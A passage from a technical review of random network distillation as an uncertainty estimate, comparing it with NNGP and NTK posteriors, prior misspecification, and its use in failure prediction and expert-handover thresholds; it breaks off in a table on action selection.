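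| Quantity at the test input | Value |
|---|---|
| NNGP posterior variance | 0.36 |
| Ensemble variance, or half the expected RND error | 0.40 |
| Expected RND error | 0.80 |
| NTK posterior variance | 1.92 |

The RND error is therefore conservative relative to the NNGP posterior, at 2.2 times its variance, but overconfident relative to the NTK posterior, at 42% of its variance. The 2020 guarantee covers only the NNGP comparison. *Epistemic Uncertainty and Observation Noise with the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Palla and Ciosek, 2024), which shares Ciosek as an author with the earlier work, describes that result as a bound relative to the kernel of a randomly initialised network and notes that it did not use the NTK.

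The gap between the RND error and the NTK variance tends to widen with depth. Consider a ReLU network without biases, scaled so that its initial outputs have variance 1. With no training data, the expected RND error is 2 at any depth, because it compares two independent random functions. The NTK prior variance is one more than the number of hidden layers, so it equals the RND error with one hidden layer and is five times as large with nine.

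This comparison depends on the scale of the NTK, which the predictions do not determine. With noise-free labels, multiplying the NTK by a constant leaves a unchanged, and therefore also the posterior mean and the RND error, but it multiplies the posterior variance by that constant. If we divided the example's NTK by 3 to give it the same prior variance as the NNGP kernel, its posterior variance would be 0.64, and the RND error of 0.80 would be conservative again. He and colleagues had to tune this scale in their classification experiments, and found that changing it could improve performance on familiar data while worsening it on unfamiliar data, or the reverse.

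They also say that one can't know in general when the wider posterior will be better, because any real model is wrong to some extent. To compare the two, they added a random, untrainable function to each member of an ensemble, which raises the ensemble's variance to that of the NTK posterior. Their experiments favoured this modified ensemble mainly when the test data differed from the training data:

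- On flight delays, with the first 700,000 flights of 2008 as training data, it did slightly worse than a standard ensemble on the flights that came next and degraded less on flights much later in the year.
- On handwritten digits, ten modified networks made about 0.2% more errors than ten standard ones. On a mixture of digits and images of letters, where every confident answer about a letter counted as wrong, their error rate among predictions with at least 60% confidence was more than 15% lower.
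- On colour photographs mixed with images of house numbers, there was no clear difference in this second measure.

### Changing the target to match the NTK posterior

Zanger and colleagues apply the same idea to RND. For the expected error to equal the NTK posterior variance, the initial difference between the two networks must have the NTK as its kernel. The predictor's starting function already supplies the NNGP part, so the target should supply the part from the earlier layers. The target described earlier does this by multiplying the gradient of the predictor's starting output by a fresh random vector whose last-layer entries are zero.

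In the example, this target has variance 2 and covariance 1. Adding the predictor's variance of 1 and covariance of 0.8 gives a variance of 3 and a covariance of 1.8, as required. After training, the expected squared error is 1.92, which does not need to be halved. Zanger and colleagues call the method Bayesian RND. In their width experiment, its errors approached the variance of He and colleagues' modified ensemble as the networks widened.

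The errors can also be used to sample from the NTK posterior. In the infinite-width limit, each output's error, as a function of the input, is a random draw from that posterior with the mean subtracted. Adding the posterior mean back gives a posterior sample, so M outputs give M independent samples. An ordinary trained network does not give exactly this mean, because its random initialization still affects its predictions after training and would add 0.40 to the variance in the example. Using the network that starts at zero avoids this extra variance.

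Bayesian RND matches the NTK posterior, but Proposition 1 does not guarantee this match. The proposition compares the error with the posterior variance under the target's own kernel, which here is only the earlier layers' part. That variance is 2 − 1²/2 = 1.5. The other 0.42 of the expected error comes from gradient descent, mostly from the predictor's random start. A change that makes the predictor more accurate can therefore push the estimate below the NTK posterior variance. For example, averaging the outputs of four predictors trained on the same target from independent starts would reduce the expected error from 1.92 to 1.62.

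The guarantee would cover the NTK posterior if the target were a random function whose kernel is the whole NTK. He et al. mention such a function, which they get by filling in the last-layer entries of the random vector as well. With this target, Proposition 1 implies that no predictor with access only to the target's values on the training inputs can have an expected error below 1.92. An ordinary predictor would have an expected error of 2.32, because its starting function adds 0.40.

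Once its gradients are fixed, this target is also exactly Gaussian at any network width, because it is a sum of fixed functions with Gaussian weights. If the gradients come from a separate random network, the target is independent of the predictor's starting weights, and the strict guarantee holds relative to the kernel that those gradients define. Redrawing only the output weights gives a similar guarantee, but it becomes trivial with far less data because that method has fewer random weights than this target, which has one for every weight in the network.

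### Estimating the NTK posterior without random targets

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues estimate the NTK posterior variance in another way in their 2024 paper. They also train extra predictors, but on fixed patterns of labels instead of the outputs of random networks. The patterns are the eigenvectors of the NTK matrix on the training inputs. Each pattern assigns one number to every training input, and its eigenvalue λ measures how much of the prior variance lies along it. With p for a trained predictor's output minus its starting output, the estimate for noise-free labels is

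Θ(x, x) − Σ λ_i p_i(x)²

This is the prior variance minus a term for the information from the training data. The one-point example has one pattern, the number 1, with an eigenvalue of 3. A predictor trained on it outputs 0.6 at the test input, so the estimate is 3 − 3 × 0.6² = 1.92.

An exact calculation needs as many predictors as there are training inputs. With fewer, the formula subtracts only some of the non-negative terms, so the result is an upper bound on the posterior variance. If the labels are noisy, training includes a penalty for moving the weights away from their starting values, and the formula has another negative term. Leaving that term out also gives an upper bound. In the example, with noise variance 1, the bound is 2.39 and the exact value is 2.19. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues prove that this omission adds at most the noise variance at a training input, or a quarter of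 the prior variance at any other input. Training further predictors on random noise can remove this excess.

These bounds assume that the predictors have converged to the infinite-width solution. If the predictor in the noise-free example output 0.8 instead of 0.6, the estimate would be 1.08, not much more than half the true value. With a random target, the same mistake could only raise the expected error. So although both methods can give upper bounds, the one based on fixed patterns can underestimate the variance if its predictor overshoots.

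The 2024 paper tests the method on one small regression problem with a one-dimensional input. Five predictors gave uncertainty bands that looked much like the exact ones. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues found the patterns by decomposing the full matrix of gradients, which they say is infeasible for larger problems. They suggest approximations that need less computation but did not implement them.

The 2024 paper's derivation also assumed that a wide network still behaves linearly in its weights when training includes the penalty. The 2025 paper, by a larger group that includes all three 2024 authors, proves this. The difference between the network and its linear approximation shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width. In experiments on synthetic data and three standard regression datasets, wider networks ended training closer to the predicted solution. The 2025 paper covers only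 the posterior mean, so it strengthens the theory behind the 2024 method but doesn't test the method's variance estimates at scale.

### Outside the infinite-width limit

The exact results require the NTK to stay constant during training, which rules out feature learning, where a network's hidden layers adapt to the data. With feature learning, the predictor's output is no longer its initial function plus a fixed linear correction, and training may remove more of that random initial function than this formula predicts. Proposition 1 still holds, but the factor of two depends on the formula, so half the error may no longer be conservative.

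Feature learning also weakens the link between RND and ensembles. At infinite width, an ensemble's variance does not depend on the task's labels, so RND can reproduce it without using them. Real ensembles learn features from the labels. If colour does not predict the label in the training data, the members of an ensemble may all learn to ignore it and make the same prediction for an object of a new colour. An RND predictor cannot learn this from a random target, so its error may be high for the same object.

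Zanger and colleagues assume infinitely small training steps and a fixed dataset, all of which is used at every step. In practice, training uses random batches. They note that NTK theory can still predict the behaviour of wide modern networks quite accurately, and that others have extended it to random batches.

The formula does not apply to an exploring agent's predictor, because the agent's dataset keeps growing. How such an agent's RND error relates to an ensemble's variance or to the NTK posterior is still an open question.

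## When the benchmark posterior is itself too confident

The conservativeness guarantees compare the distillation error with a benchmark posterior whose prior is the distribution of random target networks. The task's real function was not drawn from that prior. If it differs from a typical target, the posterior variance can be far below the actual squared error. An estimate just above the posterior variance is then also too low.

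The real function may vary faster across inputs than the target does, its outputs may be larger, or its labels may be noisy. The one-point example, where the target's correlation is 0.8 and the posterior variance is 0.36, can separate these cases. The figures below for this example are new calculations, not results from the cited papers. Unless stated otherwise, the distillation predictor and the network that makes the task's predictions both multiply the training value by 0.8.

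### A task function that varies faster

Suppose the real function has variance 1, like the target, but its values at the two inputs have a correlation of only 0.3. The distillation error does not depend on the real function, so its expected value is still 0.36. The task network's mean squared error is

1 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.8² = 1.16

This is more than three times the estimate. It is even worse than the error from always predicting zero, which is 1.

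Rivera (2026), in *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification*, splits the error of a Gaussian-process predictor with the wrong kernel into two parts. The first is the posterior variance under the true kernel, here 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, and the second is the error from using the wrong weights, here (0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.25. A better task network could remove only the 0.25, because the expected error would still be 0.91 even if the true correlation were known.

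| True correlation | Smallest possible error | Task network's error | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.16 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.64 | 0.36 |

The mismatch is dangerous only when the real function is less smooth than the target. If the real function is smoother, the uncertainty estimate is too high, which is safe.

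The extra error from a random start does not solve the problem, because the task network has a random start too. In the wide-network version of the example, where trained networks multiply the training value by 0.6, the expected RND error was 0.80. The task network's error is 1.00 plus 0.40 from its own starting function, or 1.40 in total. The NTK posterior variance of 1.92 would have exceeded this, but only at that kernel scale.

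Rivera's formula for the task error is Jeong and colleagues' formula for the expected distillation error, with the task's covariance in place of the target's. Distillation uses the task's training inputs but replaces the real function with made-up ones. If the made-up functions had the real function's covariance and the predictor learned in the same way as the task network, the expected distillation error would equal the expected task error. In the example, a target with correlation 0.3 and a predictor that still uses the weight 0.8 give an expected distillation error of exactly 1.16.

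This is a reason to choose a target about as rough as the real function, for instance by adjusting the bandwidth of Jeong and colleagues' cosine waves. It is also a reason not to make the distillation predictor better than the task network. A predictor that used the ideal weight of 0.3 would have an expected distillation error of 0.91, which satisfies Proposition 1 but is below the task network's 1.16.

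More data do not always remove the effect of a wrong correlation function. *Asymptotic analysis of the role of spatial sampling for covariance parameter estimation* (2013) considers predicting each label from all the others, with inputs on a regular grid that keeps growing. Using the wrong correlation function raises the average squared error, and in the limit this increase lies between two positive multiples of the summed squared difference between the wrong and true correlation functions. New points extend the grid without making it denser, so the distance from each predicted point to its nearest neighbours does not shrink.

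### The scale of the target's outputs

Multiplying the target's outputs by c multiplies the estimate by c², provided the predictor's outputs scale with them, but does not change the task's error. If the real function has a variance of 4 instead of 1, the task network's error is 1.44 even when the correlation of 0.8 is right, but the estimate is still 0.36. Recording the labels in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the task's squared error by 10,000 and does not change the estimate.

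The target's scale depends on how the user initialises its weights. In a ReLU network with three hidden layers and no biases, making every weight 10% larger multiplies the outputs by 1.1⁴, or about 1.46, and the posterior variance under that target's prior by about 2.1. A setting that the user may have left at a library's default can therefore double the uncertainty estimate that a system compares with its threshold.

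This matters only to a system that uses a threshold, not to one that ranks inputs. The user can rescale the target so that its outputs have the same variance as the task's labels, after allowing for label noise. But matching the variance does not correct a mismatch in smoothness. In the example with a true correlation of 0.3, both variances were already 1, and the estimate was still less than a third of the error.

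### Noisy labels

Now let the target's correlation and scale be right, but let the task's label have noise of variance 0.25. The posterior variance of the function at the test input is

1 − 0.8² / 1.25 = 0.488

With a noise-free target, the expected distillation error can be as low as 0.36.

To correct this, Ciosek and colleagues add noise of the same variance to the target's outputs. The best predictor then multiplies the noisy training value by 0.64 instead of 0.8. Its expected squared error against another noisy output at the test input is 0.488 + 0.25 = 0.738, and subtracting the noise variance gives 0.488. The error against the target's clean output is already 0.488, so subtracting 0.25 from it would leave only 0.238.

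The user should draw the noise once for each training input and keep it fixed during training. Fresh noise on every pass over the data averages out, so the predictor can learn the target's exact value and the expected error can fall back to 0.36.

A predictor that fits the fixed noisy values exactly uses the weight 0.8, so its expected error is 0.36 + 0.8² × 0.25 = 0.52. This is above the posterior variance and equals the real error of a task network that fits its own noisy labels exactly.

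The remedy requires estimating the task's noise. If the true noise variance is 1 and the user adds 0.25, the posterior variance is 0.68 but the uncertainty estimate can be 0.488.

Using Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues' weight penalty for noisy labels also means assuming a noise level. When a penalty of strength β is added to the average squared error over N training examples, a very wide network converges to the posterior mean for a noise variance of Nβ. For example, a noise variance of 0.25 with 50,000 examples requires a β of 0.000005. If someone collects ten times as much data without changing β, the assumed noise variance also increases tenfold.

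In distillation, this penalty cannot replace the artificial noise. If the predictor's kernel matches the target's, the penalty correctly lowers the weight from 0.8 to 0.64. But with a noise-free target, the expected error is only 0.36 + 0.16² ≈ 0.39, because most of the increase to 0.488 comes from noise in the training value, which the penalty does not add.

### Low uncertainty far from the data

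Even a prior that suits the task may give low uncertainty where the user expects it to be high. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, give a simple example in which only two functions are possible and they differ at every input. A single exact observation is enough to identify the right function, so the uncertainty disappears everywhere, even far from the data.

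To test whether neural networks behave like this, they studied infinitely wide networks on regression problems, where they could compute the posterior exactly and rule out approximation error. The first dataset had two clusters of points in a plane.

- With the squared exponential kernel, the common kernel exp(−d²/2) with an adjustable length scale, uncertainty was low near the clusters and high elsewhere.
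- With the kernel of a two-layer ReLU network, uncertainty did not follow the location of the data.
- A network with cosine activations gave almost the same picture as the squared exponential kernel.
- A network built from bell-shaped units did too, except that its uncertainty faded towards the edges of the plot.

They also tried other depths and two S-shaped activation functions. All these networks fitted the training task well, but their uncertainty away from the data differed widely. Finite networks of moderate width, whose posteriors they approximated by sampling, behaved much like the infinite ones.

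The difference follows from the posterior variance formula. With the squared exponential kernel, the prior variance is the same everywhere and the kernel falls towards zero with distance, so a training point reduces uncertainty only in its neighbourhood. With the ReLU kernel, by contrast, the prior variance depends on the length of the input, and the kernel's values do not track the distance between inputs.

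ReLU networks without biases are an extreme case. Multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so one exact observation at x also determines the output at 1,000x, and the posterior variance there is zero. If the training inputs form a complete ring around the origin, they determine the function over the whole plane, including the empty centre, so an uncertainty estimate of zero there satisfies the 2020 guarantee.

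D'Angelo and Henning's second dataset consisted of two concentric rings. The ReLU networks did not give high uncertainty in the centre or in the gap between the rings, where a user would want it. Jeong and colleagues found low distillation errors inside a circle of training points, which fits the same pattern.

The third test used images of handwritten digits, split into five tasks with two digits each and 1,000 training images per task. For an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, some images of clothing had much lower uncertainty than some unseen digits. This compares the least uncertain clothing image with the most uncertain digit, so it shows that the two groups overlap but not by how much. D'Angelo and Henning also searched flat slices of image space for the points of lowest uncertainty, and the images they found barely looked like digits.

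The squared exponential kernel was among the most accurate kernels on the digits but did not excel at detecting clothing. With a short length scale, unseen digits counted as unfamiliar, and with a long one, some clothing counted as familiar. No length scale avoided both problems, because some clothing images were closer to the training digits, pixel by pixel, than some test digits were.

An earlier workshop paper, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021), drew the same conclusion from low-dimensional problems alone. Both papers list Ciosek and colleagues' work among those whose tests on unfamiliar data give the false impression that the exact posterior detects such data well. The distillation error may detect unfamiliar data better than the exact posterior does, because the excess term can be high where the posterior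 variance is low. But the guarantee does not require this, so it allows an estimate near zero there.

### Does using a network already commit one to its prior?

A defender of the guarantee can reply that every Bayesian method depends on its prior. An exact Gaussian process with the same kernel would also give 0.36 when the true error is 1.16. And anyone who trains a network on the task has already assumed that its architecture suits the task, so using random networks with that architecture as the prior adds no new assumption.

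The first half of this reply is right, since the mismatch is no reason to prefer another Bayesian method with the same prior, but it is still a reason not to treat the estimate as a limit on the real error. The second half is weaker, because a prior can give good predictions even when its variance is badly wrong.

The kernel's scale is the clearest case. Without label noise, the predictions do not depend on it, as with the NTK, so even accurate predictions give no evidence about the scale.

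A prior can also assume the wrong smoothness without ruining the predictions. *Fixed-Gaussian Spectral Algorithms* (2025) studies learning with a squared exponential kernel of fixed width when the real function is much rougher than the kernel implies. With the right amount of regularisation, the predictions still improve with more data at the best possible rate. A user could therefore pick an architecture because its test accuracy is high and still have a prior that is far too smooth.

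Test accuracy is also weak evidence of how a network handles unfamiliar inputs. In one of D'Angelo and Henning's experiments, the same network fitted one-dimensional data well under two different distributions over its weights, but the uncertainties were vastly different. Moreover, a network of ordinary width learns features during training, and its success may come more from those features than from any resemblance between the real function and a random network.

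The reply is reasonable when the user actually knows something about the function. D'Angelo and Henning compared a periodic kernel with the squared exponential kernel on periodic data. The periodic kernel's test error averaged 0.014, about half the squared exponential's 0.029, and its uncertainty stayed low far from the data. If the function really is periodic everywhere, that confidence is justified. They conclude that good generalisation and high uncertainty on unfamiliar data can conflict. However, few people who initialise a ReLU network mean to claim that one observation at x determines the value at 1,000x.

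Held-out labels also provide a way to test the assumption. If the prior is right, the task's squared error divided by the posterior variance averages 1. If the true correlation is 0.3, the ratio averages 3.2. With ten held-out labels and independent Gaussian errors, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect this mismatch 84% of the time. But held-out labels usually come from the same distribution as the training data, so passing the test is no evidence that the prior is right outside that distribution.

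### Error bounds that allow for a wrong kernel

Researchers have derived error bounds for Gaussian processes that don't require knowing the exact kernel. Each bound instead relies on a weaker assumption about the real function, and several could be adapted to distillation.

One approach is to use a kernel that is deliberately too large. A kernel dominates another if subtracting the second from the first leaves a valid kernel. A random function with the larger kernel is then the sum of a function with the smaller kernel and an independent extra function, so it is at least as hard to predict. *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (2026) proves an error bound for trained models, including ones that are not Gaussian processes. The bound still holds with any kernel that dominates the model's own, though the proof assumes that the model class contains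 the true function.

For distillation, this suggests giving the target a kernel that dominates the real function's covariance. In the one-point example, the target's kernel must be multiplied by at least 3.5. At 3.5, its variance is 3.5 and its covariance is 2.8. Subtracting the real function's variance and covariance leaves 2.5 for both, which still gives a valid covariance matrix. The expected distillation error is then 3.5 × 0.36 = 1.26, above the task network's 1.16.

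A larger scale can thus make up for a target that is too smooth, but the required factor rises quickly when inputs are close together. For two inputs with a correlation of 0.99 under the target and 0.9 in reality, the factor is 10. If the target is very smooth and the real function is rough at every distance, the factor grows without limit as the inputs approach each other.

*Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) instead assumes that the real function differs by at most ε, at every input, from some function that the kernel can represent. To apply this idea to the one-point example, suppose the real function is a draw from the target's prior plus a deviation of at most 0.1 at any input. The deviation can add at most 0.1 to the error at the test input and 0.8 × 0.1 through the training label. The root-mean-square error is therefore at most 0.6 + 0.18 = 0.78,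 and the mean squared error at most 0.61. Even this small deviation could raise the mean squared error by two thirds, and the user has to know ε.

Another option is to list candidate kernels and allow for the worst one. Beckers, Umlauft and Hirche (2018), in *Mean Square Prediction Error of Misspecified Gaussian Process Models*, derive an upper bound on the squared error when the true kernel is in a known set. If the true correlation in the one-point example is between 0.3 and 0.9, and the variance is 1, their bound is 1.16. They also simulated a one-dimensional system with ten measurements and fitted a squared exponential kernel, although the true kernel was rougher. The model's variance was far below the true error. Their bound stayed above the true error, but became looser as they widened the range of candidates.

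A user of distillation could do something similar by drawing targets from several families of different smoothness and taking the highest of the families' average errors. If one of these families is the real function's prior, Proposition 1 applies to it, and the highest average is in expectation at least the posterior variance under that prior. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) gives a way to choose the range from data, by computing a confidence region for the kernel's unknown parameters. The user need not set limits in advance but must still choose the right form of kernel.

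Rivera's method measures the mismatch directly. It repeatedly leaves out a fifth of the data, predicts the missing labels, subtracts the noise variance from the squared error, and divides by the model's variance. It limits these ratios to between 0.5 and 4. To correct the model's variance at a new input, it multiplies that variance by the average ratio at nearby inputs. In simulations with up to 100 training points in a square, this generally did better than four alternatives, and its advantage grew as the assumed smoothness moved further from the truth.

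The correction can make intervals too wide when the kernel has the right form. With such a kernel and 36 training points, 95% intervals at a point near the middle of the square contained the true value 91% of the time without the correction and 97% with it. The corrected intervals were a third longer.

For distillation, the ratio would compare the task network's held-out error with the distillation error at the same inputs. In the one-point example, it would average 3.2 and raise the estimate from 0.36 to 1.16. The distillation predictor must also train without the held-out inputs, because otherwise its error there would be close to zero and the ratio would be enormous. Far from all the training data, the correction is only an average of ratios measured elsewhere, and the real function may depart from the target's prior in a different way there.

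## What tests show and what the guarantee means for handing over control

Most published tests of the distillation error check whether it is higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. A system that hands over control at a fixed threshold also needs the error to be the right size, which these tests do not measure.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

Ciosek and colleagues published the first such test with their proof. They trained on four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and measured the uncertainty on new images from those classes, images from withheld classes, and images from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They used networks with 512 outputs each and tuned the scale of the initial weights.

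The score was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A single target-predictor pair scored between 0.95 and 1.00, and plain ensembles scored between 0.82 and 0.88. Ensembles with adversarial training, which adds slightly altered images designed to mislead the network, scored 0.96.

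These differences would matter to a system that flags images whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Suppose the uncertainties of familiar and unfamiliar images follow normal distributions with equal variance, and the system flags 5% of the familiar images. It would then flag about 75% of the unfamiliar ones at an AUROC of 0.95, but only about 36% at 0.82.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates. Dividing every estimate by 1,000 would leave it unchanged, even if all the estimates then fell far below the posterior variance. So a score of 1.00 is evidence that the estimates rank well, but not that they are conservative.

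### Unfamiliar actions in offline reinforcement learning

Researchers disagreed about whether the predictor's error ranks robot actions as well as it ranks images. Rezaeifar and colleagues could not use it to tell recorded actions from unfamiliar ones, possibly because their predictor was too small.

They instead used an autoencoder, a network that compresses each action and then reconstructs it. An agent that used the reconstruction error as a penalty averaged 50.3 on 12 locomotion datasets and 42.6 on 12 hand-manipulation datasets, on a scale where 100 is the level of an expert policy. The best earlier method averaged 52.3 and 40.3, respectively.

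Nikulin and colleagues separated the actions with a larger predictor, but their agent still performed poorly when they used the distillation error as a penalty, so poor separation could not be the only problem. To find the cause, they removed the reward and trained the agent only to choose actions with a low error and to keep its choices varied. This should have led it back to the recorded actions.

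With most target architectures, the agent did not return to the recorded actions. When the target received the state and the action as one joined list, the penalty stayed well above its level on recorded actions, and the agent sometimes moved further from them during training. The agent reduced the penalty and approached the recorded actions only when the target used the state to set a multiplier and an offset for each hidden unit computed from the action. With this target, the full method performed about as well on standard locomotion tasks as a method that needs up to 50 networks.

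The conservativeness guarantee holds for each of these targets, so the expected error at a fixed action is at least the posterior variance under that target's own prior. But an agent that learns by gradient descent also needs the error to decrease towards the familiar actions, which the guarantee does not ensure.

The predictor's design also mattered. With the successful target, the average score on six datasets ranged from 67 to 100, depending on how the predictor combined states and actions. The target and data were the same in each case, so the posterior variance was also the same. Apart from chance differences between runs, the scores varied because of the excess term. The guarantee ensures only that this term is not negative.

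### Errors that count visits

An exploring agent may also need to know how often it has visited a state. Yang and colleagues tested whether the error indicates this by comparing the trained errors with 1/√n, where n is the number of times a state occurs in the data. The divergence from this pattern averaged 0.095 for random network distillation and 0.048 for their distributional version, though both figures varied widely between runs.

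One noise-free label settles the value at a state, so uncertainty can decline gradually only if the labels are noisy. Distributional RND gets noisy labels from N fixed target networks. Each time a state occurs, the predictor trains on the output of one target picked at random. After n occurrences, the best prediction is the average of the n outputs picked. On average, the squared distance between this prediction and the mean of all the targets' outputs is the variance among those outputs divided by n.

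Yang and colleagues use this fact to estimate 1/n:

(g² − μ²) / (B₂ − μ²)

Here g is the predictor's output, μ is the mean of the targets' outputs, and B₂ is the mean of their squares. The estimate is correct on average, but individual values can be negative. For example, if μ is 1 and g is 0.9, the numerator is −0.19. One part of the exploration bonus is the square root of this estimate, so an implementation has to handle negative values.

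In *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) avoid negative values. They use one random network, add fresh Gaussian noise to its output at each visit, and measure the predictor's squared distance from the noise-free output. If the predictor has learned the average of its labels at a state after n visits, this squared distance is, on average, the noise variance divided by n. They prove that the resulting estimate of 1/n varies no more than the one from distributional RND. Without noise, their method is ordinary RND.

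The argument behind the 2020 guarantee also applies to this method. The predictor is trained only on noisy labels, so its expected error against the noise-free output is at least the posterior variance given those labels. For a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the posterior variance at a state is 0.20 after one visit and 0.024 after ten. The method keeps the target's full prior variance, whereas merging N targets divides it by N. Noisy labels may also suit decisions about handing over control, because one demonstration from an inconsistent expert is not enough to establish how to act in a state.

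### Predicting that a robot will fail

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* reports tests of a method called FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks, including stacking blocks and folding a rope into a pretzel shape. The researchers caused failures by changing the objects or their starting positions. FIPER raises an alarm only if the distillation error and the entropy of the policy's proposed actions both exceed their thresholds. The entropy is low when the proposed actions fall into a few clear options and high when they scatter.

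| Score | Balanced accuracy | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation error alone | 0.67 | 18% of the way through |
| Action entropy alone | 0.74 | 25% |
| Both required | 0.78 | 30% |

The distillation error gave the earliest warnings but many false alarms. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, its alarms came on average 2% of the way through, and its balanced accuracy was 0.55. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged. A policy can often handle unfamiliar observations without failing.

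Requiring both scores to indicate failure caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successful runs. Requiring only one, with the same kind of threshold, caught every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs.

FIPER sets its thresholds by conformal prediction, which uses the scores of past successful runs to limit false alarms on new ones. The user chooses a rate δ, and a new successful run under familiar conditions then provably triggers an alarm with probability at most δ. The proof doesn't limit missed failures, because that would require examples of failure, and it doesn't cover the type of threshold that gave the 0.78 in the table. It also assumes that calibration runs are separate from training runs, but the experiments used the same runs for both. Low errors on the training runs can make the thresholds too low and increase false alarms.

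Conformal calibration also makes the overall scale of the distillation error irrelevant, because doubling every error doubles the threshold and leaves the alarms unchanged. A robot that uses such a threshold therefore gains nothing from the guarantee that the expected error is at least the posterior variance.

Both of FIPER's distillation networks receive the policy's encoding of its observations instead of the raw images. The encoding contains no information about the target's random weights, so the lower bound still holds for a prior over functions of the encoding. But if an unfamiliar obstacle doesn't change the encoding, it can't change the distillation error.

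In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared random network distillation with eight other scores for detecting failures. They used four simulated manipulation tasks, each under normal conditions and with the camera moved up 10 cm during the run. They also had a real two-armed robot fold a towel and clean up a spill. Distillation ranked in the top three in 10 of 16 simulated comparisons and 8 of 12 on the real robot. It came first in two of the simulated comparisons and none of the real ones. The most consistent score, which estimates how probable the robot's observations are, ranked in the top three in 11 of the simulated comparisons and 9 of the real ones.

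On the real robot, unfamiliar starting conditions included a crumpled towel with a spatula beside it, and a green towel instead of a white or grey one. With thresholds calibrated on ordinary runs, most methods did worse in these conditions, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of those successes should perhaps count as failures, because the robot moved slowly or jerkily. Calibrating on successful runs from the new setting helped, but the robot must first succeed there to provide those runs.

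### Calling in an expert

Biré and colleagues tested the distillation error as a signal for handing over control during training. In most of their tests, a computer program served as the expert. They compared their method with Ensemble-DAgger and Lazy-DAgger, which both compare the agent's proposed action with the expert's to determine whether the expert should take over.

| Task | Handovers: distillation | Handovers: Ensemble-DAgger | Handovers: Lazy-DAgger |
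|---|---|---|---|
| Racing game | 368 | 2,785 | 3,437 |
| Running robot | 708 | 1,452 | 312 |
| Maze | 1,214 | 2,871 | 1,238 |

The trained agents completed 94% or 95% of laps in the racing task. In the maze, agents trained with the distillation method succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 63% and 58% for the other methods. In a racing test with a human expert, the distillation method did about as well as a method in which the expert watches continuously and decides when to step in, but it took less of the expert's time because the agent could run at accelerated speed between handovers.

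These results show that using the error can reduce handovers without making the trained agent worse, but not how often the agent kept control when it should have asked for help. Such a mistake does little harm in a game. Biré and colleagues also note that their method requires the expert to take over immediately, which may be impossible or dangerous in a complex real-time setting.

Before each session, they set the threshold to a multiple of the average training error, and a factor of 2 worked best on all three tasks. Handovers therefore depend on how well the predictor has been trained. In the one-point example, a predictor that starts at zero and reaches a training error of e has an expected error of 0.36 + 0.64e at the test input. This exceeds the threshold of 2e only if e is below about 0.26.

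If e is above 0.5, the threshold is above 1, the expected error at an input unrelated to the training data. A badly trained predictor would then rarely trigger a handover to the expert, even in completely unfamiliar states. If the fit were perfect, the threshold would be zero, and almost any new state would trigger a handover.

### A fixed threshold

Suppose the user sets a fixed threshold and wants the expert to take over whenever the posterior variance exceeds it. The following table gives the probability that the estimate falls below the threshold and the agent wrongly keeps control. It assumes no excess term and independent Gaussian errors on k outputs, so that the estimate follows the scaled chi-squared law.

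| k | Posterior variance 20% above threshold | 50% above | 100% above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 59% | 52% |
| 10 | 40% | 24% | 11% |
| 85 | 14% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 512 | 0.25% | negligible | negligible |

The row for 85 roughly represents a pair with two hidden layers of 512 ReLU units and 512 outputs that are not independent. Such a pair misses about one in seven inputs that are 20% above the threshold, whereas a pair with 512 independent outputs would miss one in 400.

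The networks in Biré and colleagues' racing and maze experiments had a hidden size of 32, the smallest in their search. For a target with one hidden layer of 32 ReLU units, the effective k cannot exceed about 13, however many outputs the target has. At k = 13, the agent would wrongly keep control at about 37% of inputs whose uncertainty is 20% above a fixed threshold.

Multiplying the estimate by a safety factor reduces misses but causes unnecessary handovers. At k = 10, a factor of 2.5 limits misses to 5% for an input right at the threshold, but the system then hands over control 64% of the time at an input whose posterior variance is half the threshold. At k = 512, a factor of 1.11 achieves the same 5% limit and almost never causes a handover at such an input.

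An excess term also causes unnecessary handovers. In the infinite-width version of the one-point example, the NNGP posterior variance is 0.36 and the expected RND error is 0.80. With a threshold of 0.5, the variance is low enough that the expert is not needed, but the RND error exceeds the threshold almost always at k = 512 and 79% of the time at k = 10. Halving the error lowers its average to 0.40 and these rates to about 0.01% and 25%.

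Using the expected error without halving it shrinks the region where the agent can act alone, and the region shrinks more when there are more input dimensions. With one training input and the common kernel exp(−d²/2), the posterior variance at distance d from that input is 1 − exp(−d²), which reaches a threshold of 0.36 at a distance of 0.67. An expected error of twice the posterior variance reaches the same threshold at 0.45. The region therefore shrinks to 44% of its area in two dimensions and to less than 2% of its volume in ten.

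### Choosing the action with the lowest error

The miss rates for a fixed threshold apply only when the input is chosen without looking at the errors, not when an agent picks the action with the lowest error. The table shows the median of the lowest estimate when every candidate action has a posterior variance of 1, there is no excess, and the errors are independent.

| Candidate actions | k = 10 | k = 85 | k = 512 |
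|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
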